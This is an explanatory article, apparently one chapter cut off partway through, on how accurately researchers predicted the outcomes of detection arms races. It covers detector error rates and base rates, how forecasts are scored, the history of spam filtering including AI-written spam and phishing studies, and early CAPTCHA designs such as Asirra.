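# How Well Researchers Have Predicted the Outcomes of Detection Arms Races

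## How a prediction about detection can be scored

A detection arms race is a contest between people who build tests to pick out unwanted items and people who alter those items to pass the tests. For example, email providers filter out spam, spammers reword it, and providers adjust the filters. Similar contests involve malware (software written to do harm), bots (automated accounts), and CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. AI-generated text, images and video have started another. Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they try to tell whether a system is behaving as it should or only appears to be.

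Researchers, executives, vendors and journalists have long predicted how detection arms races would turn out. Some expected a new filter to end the problem, and others expected every test to fail eventually. Many specialists now take the pessimistic view of AI-generated content and also of oversight, meaning the ways people or other programs check what an AI system is doing and why. How far to trust them depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts of the same sort were. Checking those forecasts requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

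### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a program or procedure that sorts items into a target class (spam, bots, AI-written essays) and everything else. An evader is anyone who changes an item so that a detector misclassifies it, such as a spammer, a student rewording a chatbot's essay, or a researcher testing the detector.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of target items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent items it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag those above some threshold, so whoever sets the threshold can always catch more target items by wrongly flagging more innocent ones.

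To measure a false positive rate, researchers need items they know are innocent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so every flag was an error. Two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, made very few errors when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label and accepted its less confident verdicts. A statement that a detector "has a low false positive rate" is therefore incomplete without the labels and confidence levels that count as a flag.

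*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied the same idea to 1.77 million English web pages and checked whether two detectors make the same mistakes. Both wrongly flagged the same 5,278 human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. When errors are unrelated, their rates multiply, so two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of pages will both wrongly flag only one page in 10,000. But the two detectors' misses on AI-written text overlapped somewhat, so a second detector catches fewer of the items the first one missed than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

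### Why the base rate matters

A teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is to be AI-written. That depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all items that belong to the target class.

If a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 are AI-written, it flags 450 of the AI-written essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. Of those 545 flags, 450 are correct, or about 83%.

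Now suppose that only 50 of the 10,000 essays are AI-written, a base rate of 0.5%. The same detector flags 45 of them, along with about 100 of the 9,950 human essays. Only 31% of its flags are right. To get back to 83%, its makers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1%, a tenth of what it was. In general, with base rate b, true positive rate T and false positive rate F:

share of flags that are right = (b × T) / (b × T + (1 − b) × F)

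In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) works through a similar case and warns about detectors that report "98% AI-generated". The figure may be a rescaled score, or an estimate of the percentage of sentences that look machine-made. Readers need to know what base rate the detector's makers assumed before they can treat it as the probability that a student cheated.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for intrusion detection, the search for break-ins to computer systems. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that people in the field still had no clear idea of how low a false positive rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected. Only later did they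 work out that the rarity of real attacks was the reason. So a vendor can be correct about a detector's error rates while its customers are overwhelmed by false alarms.

### Evaders who know the detector

Error rates on unaltered items are also a poor guide to how well a detector works against a determined evader. An adaptive attack is an attempt at evasion designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A student who knows which detector the school uses and runs drafts through it until one passes is making an adaptive attack, but a student who just swaps a few words and hopes to pass is not.

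The stricter definition comes from research on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker starts after the defender has fully specified the defence and may use everything known about it, limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker can know and do. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may attack again.

The order matters because existing attacks were built against existing defences. They may fail against a new one simply because they do not fit it, which is why *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Adaptive attacks attempted by a defence's own designers are not enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had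 attempted such attacks. How to score a prediction that a detector will hold therefore depends heavily on which evaders the forecaster had in mind.

### Technical, operational and societal predictions

A technical prediction is about whether a given detector can be evaded, or whether machines can pass a given test. An operational prediction is about whether a service protected by detectors will stay usable. A societal prediction is about how much harm the evaders will do.

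It is easy to move from predicting that a detector will be beaten to predicting what will happen as a result. Suppose that in January 2027 a security researcher studies a filter that blocks advertisements in a newspaper's online comments. She predicts that by the end of 2028 somebody will publish a program that gets advertisements past the filter at least 90% of the time, and the newspaper will close its comments as a result. In May 2028 a student publishes a program that succeeds 94% of the time. The newspaper limits new accounts to one comment a day and has a moderator check their links. Advertisements stay below 1% of comments, and the comment section stays open.

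The researcher was right about the filter but wrong about the newspaper, which had other ways to keep its comments readable. Neither result shows how much money swindlers take from the public. The swindlers may have switched from newspaper comments to text messages. This would be displacement, in which evaders move to another method or target instead of beating the detector.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds that people in computer security generally make the same mistake of assuming that what can happen will happen, even though many possible things never do. He quotes a popular textbook as saying that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, mentions that he used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

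Forecasts of AI progress give some reason to expect accuracy to differ between kinds of prediction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Most of their other forecasts of test scores were fairly close too, though they expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where the best system reached 82%. They were less accurate about effects outside the tests. They predicted that three AI companies would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. The survey covered a single year and a self-selected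 group, and none of its questions was directly about detection.

### What makes a prediction scorable

To score a prediction, someone must resolve it, which means judging it true or false by a stated measure and date. This usually requires a threshold as well. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples from old forecasting exercises. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because it has dates but no accuracy threshold for "reliable."

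The date matters because, as Herley points out, a claim that something will happen can come true at any time but can never be proven false without a time limit. In a detection arms race this favours the pessimist, since no number of quiet years can disprove "somebody will beat this filter" or prove "nobody will ever beat this filter".

The prediction "AI writing will become undetectable" is too vague to score. A scorable version might be that on 31 December 2028, no detector on sale will catch more than 60% of the AI-written essays in a named test collection while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the human ones. Whoever scores it must still decide what "AI-written" means. Schnell lists awkward cases, including a writer who takes an outline from a chatbot but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument and then rewrites a chatbot's draft paragraph by paragraph. Two honest judges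 could classify these cases differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same prediction.

The measure that a prediction depends on can also disappear before the prediction is scored. The survey that Epoch AI scored asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people too effectively. OpenAI dropped the category during the year, so the question had no answer.

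### Scoring probabilities and ranges

When a forecaster attaches a probability to a prediction, it is usually scored with the Brier score, because marking it true or false would ignore the probability. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines the score as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

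Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to an event that happens, and 70% and 20% to two events that do not. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Because the Brier score squares the errors, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, under which forecasters score whatever probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, and notes that the rule is not "proper". This rule rewards exaggeration, since a forecaster who believes an outcome is 80% likely can expect 0.68 points for reporting 80% and 0.80 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same forecaster can expect 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

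The score on a single event can be a poor guide to a forecaster's overall accuracy. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) gave a 2.3% probability to a result that AI achieved in July 2025, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question were poor, at 0.95 and 0.84. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved.

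The same analysis found that individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules are also a useful check on detection forecasts. A prediction that spammers will still be sending spam next year deserves little credit because it is almost certain to be right.

Forecasters often predict a quantity by giving a 90% interval, a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. For example, a forecaster might predict that the best detector's true positive rate on some test will be between 40% and 70% at the end of 2028. If it turns out to be 75%, the interval missed, but even a good forecaster's intervals should miss about one time in ten. If the questions are unrelated, a forecaster whose intervals deserve 90% confidence has about a 7% chance of missing three or more times in ten, so that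 many misses are a reason to suspect the forecaster's intervals but don't prove them wrong.

These tools are of limited use for older predictions. In most of the forecasting exercises that Muehlhauser examined, forecasters gave little or no indication of their confidence, or used words such as "likely" that readers interpret very differently. A prediction without a probability can only be judged true, false, partly true or unscorable.

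### Which predictions count

Only predictions made before the outcome count in the cases of spam, CAPTCHAs, malware and the rest. An explanation of why a filter was bound to fail is not evidence of foresight if it was written afterwards. Each case includes the forecaster's role, because a vendor who says a filter will keep working is also selling it, and a researcher who has just broken one has reasons to stress how easily filters break. Vague claims get the label "unscorable", even when they sound right in hindsight.

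The choice of predictions is harder to get right. Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Famous failures are easier to find than sober forecasts in conference papers that turned out correct, because people keep writing about them. For example, Bill Gates promised in January 2004 that spam would be "solved" within two years, and Prince (2009) was still writing about it in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*.

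*The track record of futurists seems fine* describes one remedy. Its author wanted forecasters whose fame did not rest on being right, and chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research group Arb then went through 475 files of their non-fiction, extracted every prediction it could find, and rated each for truth and difficulty. Asimov was right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Nobody has compiled such a complete collection for detection arms races, but research papers are a partial substitute. Researchers often mention in them what they expect evaders to do next, and few readers go back to check.

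## Email spam

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or defraud recipients. It grew from roughly 10% of email in 1998 to more than half by late 2003. Meanwhile, programmers, executives and academics began to forecast how the fight against it would end, and several forecasts were specific enough to score.

### How Graham's filter worked

Paul Graham, a programmer, spent about six months writing rules to recognize spam. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. But the last few percent of spam was hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives. He replaced the rules with a filter based on word counts, which he described in *A Plan for Spam* (2002).

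He began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 innocent ones. His program splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include prices, pieces of web addresses and scraps of formatting code. It also counts tokens in the headers, the lines that record who sent a message and which servers carried it. For each token it then computes a spam probability:

p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

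Here b and g are the number of times the token occurs in the spam and in the innocent mail, and B and G are the number of messages in each collection. Graham doubled g to avoid losing real messages, which he thought was about ten times worse for most users than receiving a spam. In a follow-up essay that December, Graham (2002) gave the example of "cash", which might occur in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 innocent ones. Its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or .971, without the doubling and .943 with it. The program keeps every probability between .01 and .99, and it gives .4 to a word in neither collection.

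When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from .5 in either direction and combines them:

P = (p1 × p2 × … × p15) / (p1 × p2 × … × p15 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p15))

Graham's filter treats a message as spam if P, the combined probability that it is spam, is above .9. In his example, a message contains two words, "sex" and "sexy", which had spam probabilities of .97 and .99 in his mail. Multiplying these gives .9603, and multiplying their complements, .03 and .01, gives .0003. P is therefore .9603 / (.9603 + .0003), or 99.97%.

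Graham saw a great advantage in his filter producing a real probability instead of a score, but this slightly overstated how accurate the number was. The formula treats each word as separate evidence. Messages that contain "sexy" probably contain "sex" more often than other spam does, so it counts some evidence twice. It also assumes that spam and innocent mail are equally common. If only one message in ten were spam, the same two words would give a probability of 99.7%. These errors made little difference in practice because most messages got probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

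Graham wanted each user to have a separate set of counts. He wrote programs in a language called Lisp, and no spam he had received contained that word, so it worked like a password for sending him mail. One spam got through because it happened to mention three other programming languages and the name Morris, which belonged to a friend of his. Trained and tested on his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages.

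### Two forecasts about the same message

Graham concluded that spammers could get around any other barrier, but they had to deliver a message, and if software could recognize the message, "there is no way they can get around that". He expected filters to force spammers to cut their sales talk until only a friendly line and a link remained.

Jeremy Bowers replied on his website with *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, while programmers were still developing most of the new filters. He imagined almost the same message, a polite reply about "the proposal" with a link, and expected it to make filtering useless. Spammers would build their own Bayesian filters and adjust each message until it passed, which is an adaptive attack in the sense used for image classifiers. A message that passed would contain no obvious sign of being spam. Marking it as spam would then make the filter worse, because the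 filter would start to treat phrases like "I think you should consider" as signs of spam, and false positives would increase. A later impossibility theorem about detecting AI-written text uses much the same reasoning.

Bowers also thought that no better automated technique was left to try. He predicted that Bayesian filters would stop working less than one year after wide deployment, and that the stealthier spam would leave inboxes worse off. He invited anyone who disagreed to set a date with him, a year after deployment, to meet and check his forecast.

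Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that AOL had released Bayesian filters by August 2003, so a fair deadline is about August 2004. Spammers were already attacking the filters directly, but Graham's still caught over 99.7% of spam. They added random dictionary words, which made little difference because such words were about as common in spam as in other mail. They also misspelled incriminating words, which made their spam easier to catch, since Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" .9998. Short messages with a link had also appeared. The filter caught nearly all of these, though they made up most of the 0.3% of spam that it missed.

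Bowers's forecast was false. In early 2007 spam made up as much as 80% of email, but only a small fraction of it reached readers, most of whom considered it an annoyance. He was also wrong that automated filtering could not improve further. Microsoft's engineers had adopted methods that adjust the weights of all the words together, which could halve the spam that got past a filter like Graham's. Other researchers had found that data compression worked even better in tests. They compressed each message with a model of spam and a model of good mail, and checked which made it smaller.

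His argument was weak mainly because he reasoned almost entirely about wording. A spammer can imitate the wording of an ordinary email, but the message still has to come from some machine and lead to some website. Graham's filter counted tokens from both. Graham had guessed in 2002 that innocent-looking headers would be harder to produce than innocent-looking text. A year later he judged that headers alone would be enough to catch most spam.

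But Bowers was right about how spammers would behave. They opened accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and sent themselves test messages until they learned how to beat the filter. Some defences had worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of their being switched on. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail contained letters disguised as numeric codes, which a mail program would turn back into text. This was easy to detect because real mail rarely contains letters encoded this way, and the share fell to 0% in 2004. Over the same period, the share containing words split by invisible formatting, a trick with many varieties, rose from 7% to 15%.

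Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. To keep up, Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good. But when researchers ran old and new filters on old and new email, the age of the email made no material difference to how well the filters performed. Spammers may have been rotating through tricks without making spam harder to catch overall.

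### What became of Graham's content filters

Graham was partly right about what future spam would look like. The line of text with a link that he predicted appeared within a year, but it did not become the dominant form. Late in 2006, Princeton CITP's *Spam is Back* described messages with images instead of text, random noise to make them harder to analyze, and fewer links. The same post said that six months earlier, the conventional wisdom had been that filters were winning, and one venture capitalist had declared spam a solved problem. Graham had written in December 2002 that spam sent as images was easy to catch. By 2007 spammers were randomizing the images and surrounding them with innocuous text, and filter researchers considered these messages among the hardest to identify.

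His central claim, that content filters could keep stopping spam, was partly right. Email stayed usable, in large part because of filters that learn from examples, but the claim held up less well for content alone. By 2007 many researchers suspected that there were too many ways to disguise a message, and they had turned to evidence about the sender. Shared blacklists blocked machines that had recently sent spam. Spammers responded by renting computers that other criminals had infected, or by sending tens of millions of messages in the hour or so before the lists were updated.

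Engineers also developed standards for email authentication, a form of provenance. Sender ID and DKIM let a receiving server check whether a message came from the domain it named. Sender ID appeared in 2004, and at first spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, since anyone could register a new domain and authenticate mail from it. By early 2007, almost 40% of non-spam email complied with it. Authentication lets receivers build up a reputation for each domain and stops spammers from posing as a reputable one, though it does not show that a sender is honest.

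Graham's filter used headers, so his plan included some evidence about senders. But he predicted that Bayesian filtering would be the single most effective weapon against spam, and he wanted the filter's counts to differ for every user so that spammers could not tune their messages. Hotmail instead trained its filters on mail from huge numbers of users, which let it react quickly to a new attack but also gave spammers one large target to practise on.

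### Gates's promise and the cost of sending

In January 2004, Bill Gates promised that spam would be solved in two years. He did not expect filters to be the "magic solution", according to the Irish Examiner's *Gates vows to have spam swallowed in two years*, because spammers used random words and replaced text with pictures. CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006* lists three methods he proposed instead. Senders might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could handle, their computers might have to do a calculation that was trivial for one message but impractical for millions, or recipients might set a price for email from strangers and collect it only if the message was unwanted. Gates thought the third method was the most promising and predicted that it would be "dominant" in the long run.

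The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor first proposed the calculation puzzle, known as proof-of-work, in 1992. In the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the time with one number after another, running each combination through a scrambling function until the result starts with enough zeros. Finding a number that works takes many attempts, but anyone can check it with a single calculation.

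Four months after Gates's speech, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. Laurie worked in industry and Clayton at Cambridge. They corrected an arithmetic error that September, and the figures below are the corrected ones.

A spammer's computer costs about a dollar a day, including the machine, electricity and connection. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, the spammer breaks even at 20,000 messages a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes 4.3 seconds to solve for each message would limit the machine to that number. But if puzzles made spam scarcer, the price per message might return to an earlier high of 0.1 cents. A spammer who also wanted to earn a dollar a day per machine would then need to send only 2,000 messages a day from each one, and the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds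 to prevent the machine from sending more.

Spammers could also steal computing time. If they controlled a million infected computers, cutting spam to 1% of the about 25 billion legitimate emails sent each day would mean limiting each infected machine to 250 messages a day. Each message would then need a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, so it would have to spend nearly six hours a day solving puzzles.

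Many people send far more email than average. An analysis of one day of records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider compared hourly sending rates, since spammers would run their machines around the clock and ordinary users would not. It found that the limit for infected machines would obstruct 13% of legitimate senders.

In May they had concluded that proof-of-work "will not be a solution to the problem of spam". In September they claimed only that a simple scheme with a puzzle on every email was not viable. This narrower claim did not rule out the proposal in *Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006), which argued that puzzles would be effective if their difficulty depended on the sender's reputation. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that infected computers made proof-of-work unusable.

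The forecast held, since no universal scheme came into use, but it was never tested directly. Microsoft did build puzzles into Outlook 2007. But such a scheme is of little use until nearly everyone adopts it, which gives people little reason to adopt it early, so it might have failed even if the arithmetic had been more favorable. Payment schemes had a similar practical problem, because, according to an analyst Prince quotes, nobody could bill spammers they couldn't find.

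### Why spammers did not give up

Graham had hoped that filters would deter spammers as well as block their mail. If filters became good enough, he wrote, "the spammers will actually stop sending it". His December essay describes a spammer who charged $22,000 to send an advertisement to 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses by a factor of 100, the mailing would be worth $220, which Graham doubted would cover the spammer's costs. He added that this would work only if filters protected the people who respond to spam. There could be as few as 15 of them per million recipients, and they were perhaps the least likely to set up a filter.

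In August 2003 he suggested that having to write in more neutral language might put most spammers out of business, and added, "We'll see in the coming year." The forecast failed over that year. Brightmail, a filtering company, estimated that spam rose from 56% of email in November 2003 to 65% in June 2004. Laurie and Clayton used those estimates in the two versions of their paper, which put the daily volume at 32 billion messages and then 47 billion.

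Later evidence suggests that responses did fall by about as much as Graham had hoped. *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, describes how they infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers, in spring 2008 and tracked some of the spam that passed through it. Nearly 348 million emails for an online pharmacy led to 28 visits to its purchase page, about one for every 12 million emails. At Graham's low estimate of 15 responses per million, the same mailing would have brought in about 5,200, almost 200 times as many. The two figures may define a response differently, and one campaign cannot represent all spam. But the spammers were still sending these emails despite the low response rate.

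Graham had not allowed for the possibility that costs could also collapse. By 2007 at least one botnet operator was renting out infected computers for $3 a month each. A hijacked machine at Laurie and Clayton's British provider sent about 21,000 emails a day. At that rate, the rent was roughly 0.0005 cents per email, a tenth of what spammers charged in 2004.

*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in a computing journal, offered a more surprising explanation, drawing on a 2005 model by the economists Pavlov, Melville and Plice in which spammers compete for a fixed amount of readers' attention. Suppose a reader opens one spam a day and 50 reach the inbox, so that each has a 2% chance of being opened. If a filter then blocks nine out of ten, only five arrive, and each of those has a 20% chance. In this extreme case, a spam message still has a 2% chance of being opened,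 because it has a 10% chance of being delivered and then a 20% chance of being opened. The full model predicted that better filters would lead people to send more spam.

Spam increased as the model predicted, at least at first. The New York Times reported in December 2006 that spam had doubled. The model also implies that new spammers will replace any who are driven out, and Prince reports that spam regained about 80% of its former level within three months of the shutdown of McColo, a hosting company. But the model did not specify when spam would increase or by how much, and cheap botnets would have increased it whether or not filters improved. *Spam is Back* attributes the 2006 surge to falling costs, so it remains uncertain whether better filters caused it.

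If spammers' costs were so low, their income might be an easier target. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected three months of spam and made over 100 purchases from the sites it advertised, to learn which businesses each sale depended on. Web addresses and servers were easy to replace, but banks willing to process the payments were not. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) lists the three banks' locations as Azerbaijan, St. Kitts and Nevis, and Latvia. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, put the profit of a business that paid spammers to advertise at 16.3%, so losing even a modest share of its sales could hurt it. Virus Bulletin cautioned that closing the banks would not end spam, partly because much of it sold nothing directly.

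### What "solved" would have to mean

CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported industry opinions after Gates's two-year deadline for solving spam had passed. Scott Chasin of MX Logic, which sold email security, said the promise had plainly failed and that anyone could confirm this by opening an inbox. Maurene Caplan Grey, an independent analyst, thought spam had been solved because filtering had made it manageable. MX Logic's own figures showed spam falling from 77% of email in 2004 to 68% in 2005, a drop Chasin dismissed as too small for users to notice.

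Gates was right only if "solved" means that most people's inboxes are tolerable, whatever the method. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* accepts that he was right in this sense. But inboxes became tolerable mostly because of filters, which he had played down, and his forecast that payment would dominate was false. If "solved" means that spammers stopped, both he and Graham were far off. Graham's more modest claim, that filters would at least let people see less spam, came true.

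Bowers was right only if a "solution" has to keep working without maintenance. A Bayesian filter that nobody retrained might well have become useless within a year, but he predicted that filters would fail even if their users kept correcting them. Laurie and Clayton's forecast can be judged without defining victory over spam. They gave numbers to support their claim that one scheme could not reach a stated target without obstructing legitimate senders.

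### Spam written by AI

In 2003, Graham made another prediction that took about twenty years to test. He wrote that software could insert random words into a spam email or misspell the incriminating ones, but could not rewrite the message in less spammy language: "It would take AI to do that." He thought swapping individual words for neutral phrases would fail because filters would learn the phrases.

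In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested two ways of disguising old spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, already caught. Replacing words that appeared on a list of more than 750 spammy words got at most 0.4% of messages through. They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to make the messages less aggressive and less like spam. The filter passed 9.4% of these rewritten messages when they kept their original headers and 73.7% when they had only minimal headers.

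Graham was right that the rewriting would require AI, and the gap between 9.4% and 73.7% supports his view of headers. The higher figure calls for caution because it comes from only 137 messages, and with minimal headers SpamAssassin had already missed 91% of the spam before anyone rewrote it. Most of the messages were about twenty years old. Graham expected filters to recover by retraining on the rewritten spam, but Josten and Weis report no such retraining.

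Rewriting each message cost about 0.17 cents. That is more than 30 times what spammers charged to send one email in 2004, but a spammer can send the same rewritten text to thousands of people.

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to study malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They checked their AI-text detectors against emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025, AI wrote 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails in which a fraudster targets a business, typically by asking a senior employee for a wire transfer. The researchers regard the 51% as a conservative estimate. Spammers seemed to be using AI mainly to polish their English and to produce many versions of the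 same message.

The sample consisted of emails that Barracuda had already detected. Columbia's announcement, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), omits this and refers to "all spam emails". It also quotes the lead author as saying that AI makes spam harder to detect, which may be true but cannot be shown from detected spam alone. AI's share of all spam is higher than 51% if AI helps messages get past filters, and lower if AI-written spam is easier to catch. The finding does show that spammers use AI heavily and that filters still catch a great deal of the spam they produce with it.

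AI also weakens an assumption behind Graham's personal filters. He thought spammers could not pad a message with words that a particular user's filter scored as innocent, because they couldn't learn about that person's friends and work. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) automated something close to this. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. The researchers searched the web for the email addresses of people at a university, had language models summarize the results, and generated a message for each person. About 7,700 people took part through the university's security training. They clicked on 10.0% of the personalized messages and 3.9% of the generic ones. It made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic messages, so the gain came from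 the personal details.

The experiment measured clicks, so it does not show how many such messages a filter would stop. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. That is still a small test for a mail provider. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, finding no false positives would be compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 0.8%, or about eight legitimate messages lost in every thousand.

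Personalizing a message cost Czybik and colleagues about 3 cents, roughly 600 times the 2004 price of sending a spam. A pill seller who needs millions of emails to find one customer couldn't afford that, but a fraudster hoping for a large wire transfer easily could. Yet in Barracuda's sample, AI was much less common in business fraud than in ordinary spam, possibly because people were still better at writing personalized messages. The messages that Czybik and colleagues personalized by hand drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients. However, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* found that AI matched human experts, with click rates of 54% each. Czybik and colleagues also describe their AI result as a lower bound, since they used freely available models and made little effort to tune them.

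## CAPTCHAs

Spammers could use programs to open thousands of free email accounts every minute. In 2000 Yahoo asked researchers at Carnegie Mellon University for a way to keep such programs out. They produced the CAPTCHA, a "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A CAPTCHA gives every visitor a task and treats those who fail as bots. Its true positive rate is the share of bots that fail, and its false positive rate is the share of people who fail.

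### The win-win argument

Cryptographers assume, because they cannot prove it, that nobody will ever factor very large numbers quickly. They then prove that anyone who broke their system could also factor such numbers. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues applied this approach to artificial intelligence. They defined a CAPTCHA as a test that most people pass, together with a proof that any program with a high success rate could also solve a problem AI researchers consider hard.

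The proof is almost immediate for the simplest tests. If a test asks what a distorted word is, a program that passes 30% of the time has solved 30% of the cases of that reading problem. Another test asks whether one picture is a distorted copy of another. A program that does this well enough can also find the original of a distorted picture in a large collection, by comparing the distorted picture with each one in the collection.

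"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" describes CAPTCHAs as a "win-win situation" because either a CAPTCHA remains unbroken and websites can use it to tell people from computers, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem.

This argument cannot be wrong as a forecast of whether CAPTCHAs would last, because it allows for both outcomes and sets no date. The paper conceded that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. But the argument rules out a third outcome, in which evaders get past the test without advancing AI, and that claim can be checked.

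Von Ahn and colleagues tried to rule out some ways of passing the test without any progress in AI. They assumed that the evader knows exactly how the test works, apart from the random numbers used to generate each puzzle. They also excluded tests that depend on a secret database, since anyone who obtained the database could pass.

They also argued that a small gap between people and programs would be enough to tell them apart, because a website can set several puzzles. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program 10%. If a site sets five puzzles and requires three correct answers, people pass 99.1% of the time and the program 0.9%. But halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of puzzles required. If the program improves to 80%, the site needs about 270 puzzles to separate the two equally well. At ten seconds each, that would take 45 minutes.

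The gap was already closing for the best-known CAPTCHA. The 2003 paper's first example was Yahoo's test, which used distorted words. Near the end, the paper reported that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed this test about 80% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues found this encouraging because Mori and Malik considered their program a significant advance in reading text.

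### Asirra and the one-in-54,000 forecast

Websites responded to such programs by distorting the letters further, which also made them harder for people to read. The New York Times' *A Dog or a Cat?* (2007) quoted the technology chief of an employment agency, who estimated that he failed Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA one time in four. The article also described a replacement from Microsoft that asked visitors to pick out the cats or the dogs from a set of photographs. "For software, this is wildly hard," said John Douceur, one of its designers.

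Elson, Douceur and colleagues published the details later that year in *Asirra* (2007). Each test used 12 photographs from a collection of three million belonging to Petfinder, a website that finds homes for pets. In user studies, people passed 99.6% of the time and took less than half a minute. The designers estimated that a computer had at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, "barring a major advance in machine vision". Because the test relied on a private database, it did not strictly meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA.

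A program that guesses at random classifies all 12 photographs correctly once in 4,096 (2¹²) attempts. To estimate what a better program could do, the designers relied on an informal poll of computer vision experts. According to a description of the photographs on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the experts thought it would be difficult to classify more than 60% of them correctly without a major advance. A program with 60% accuracy would pass 0.2% of the time (0.6¹²), or once in 459 attempts.

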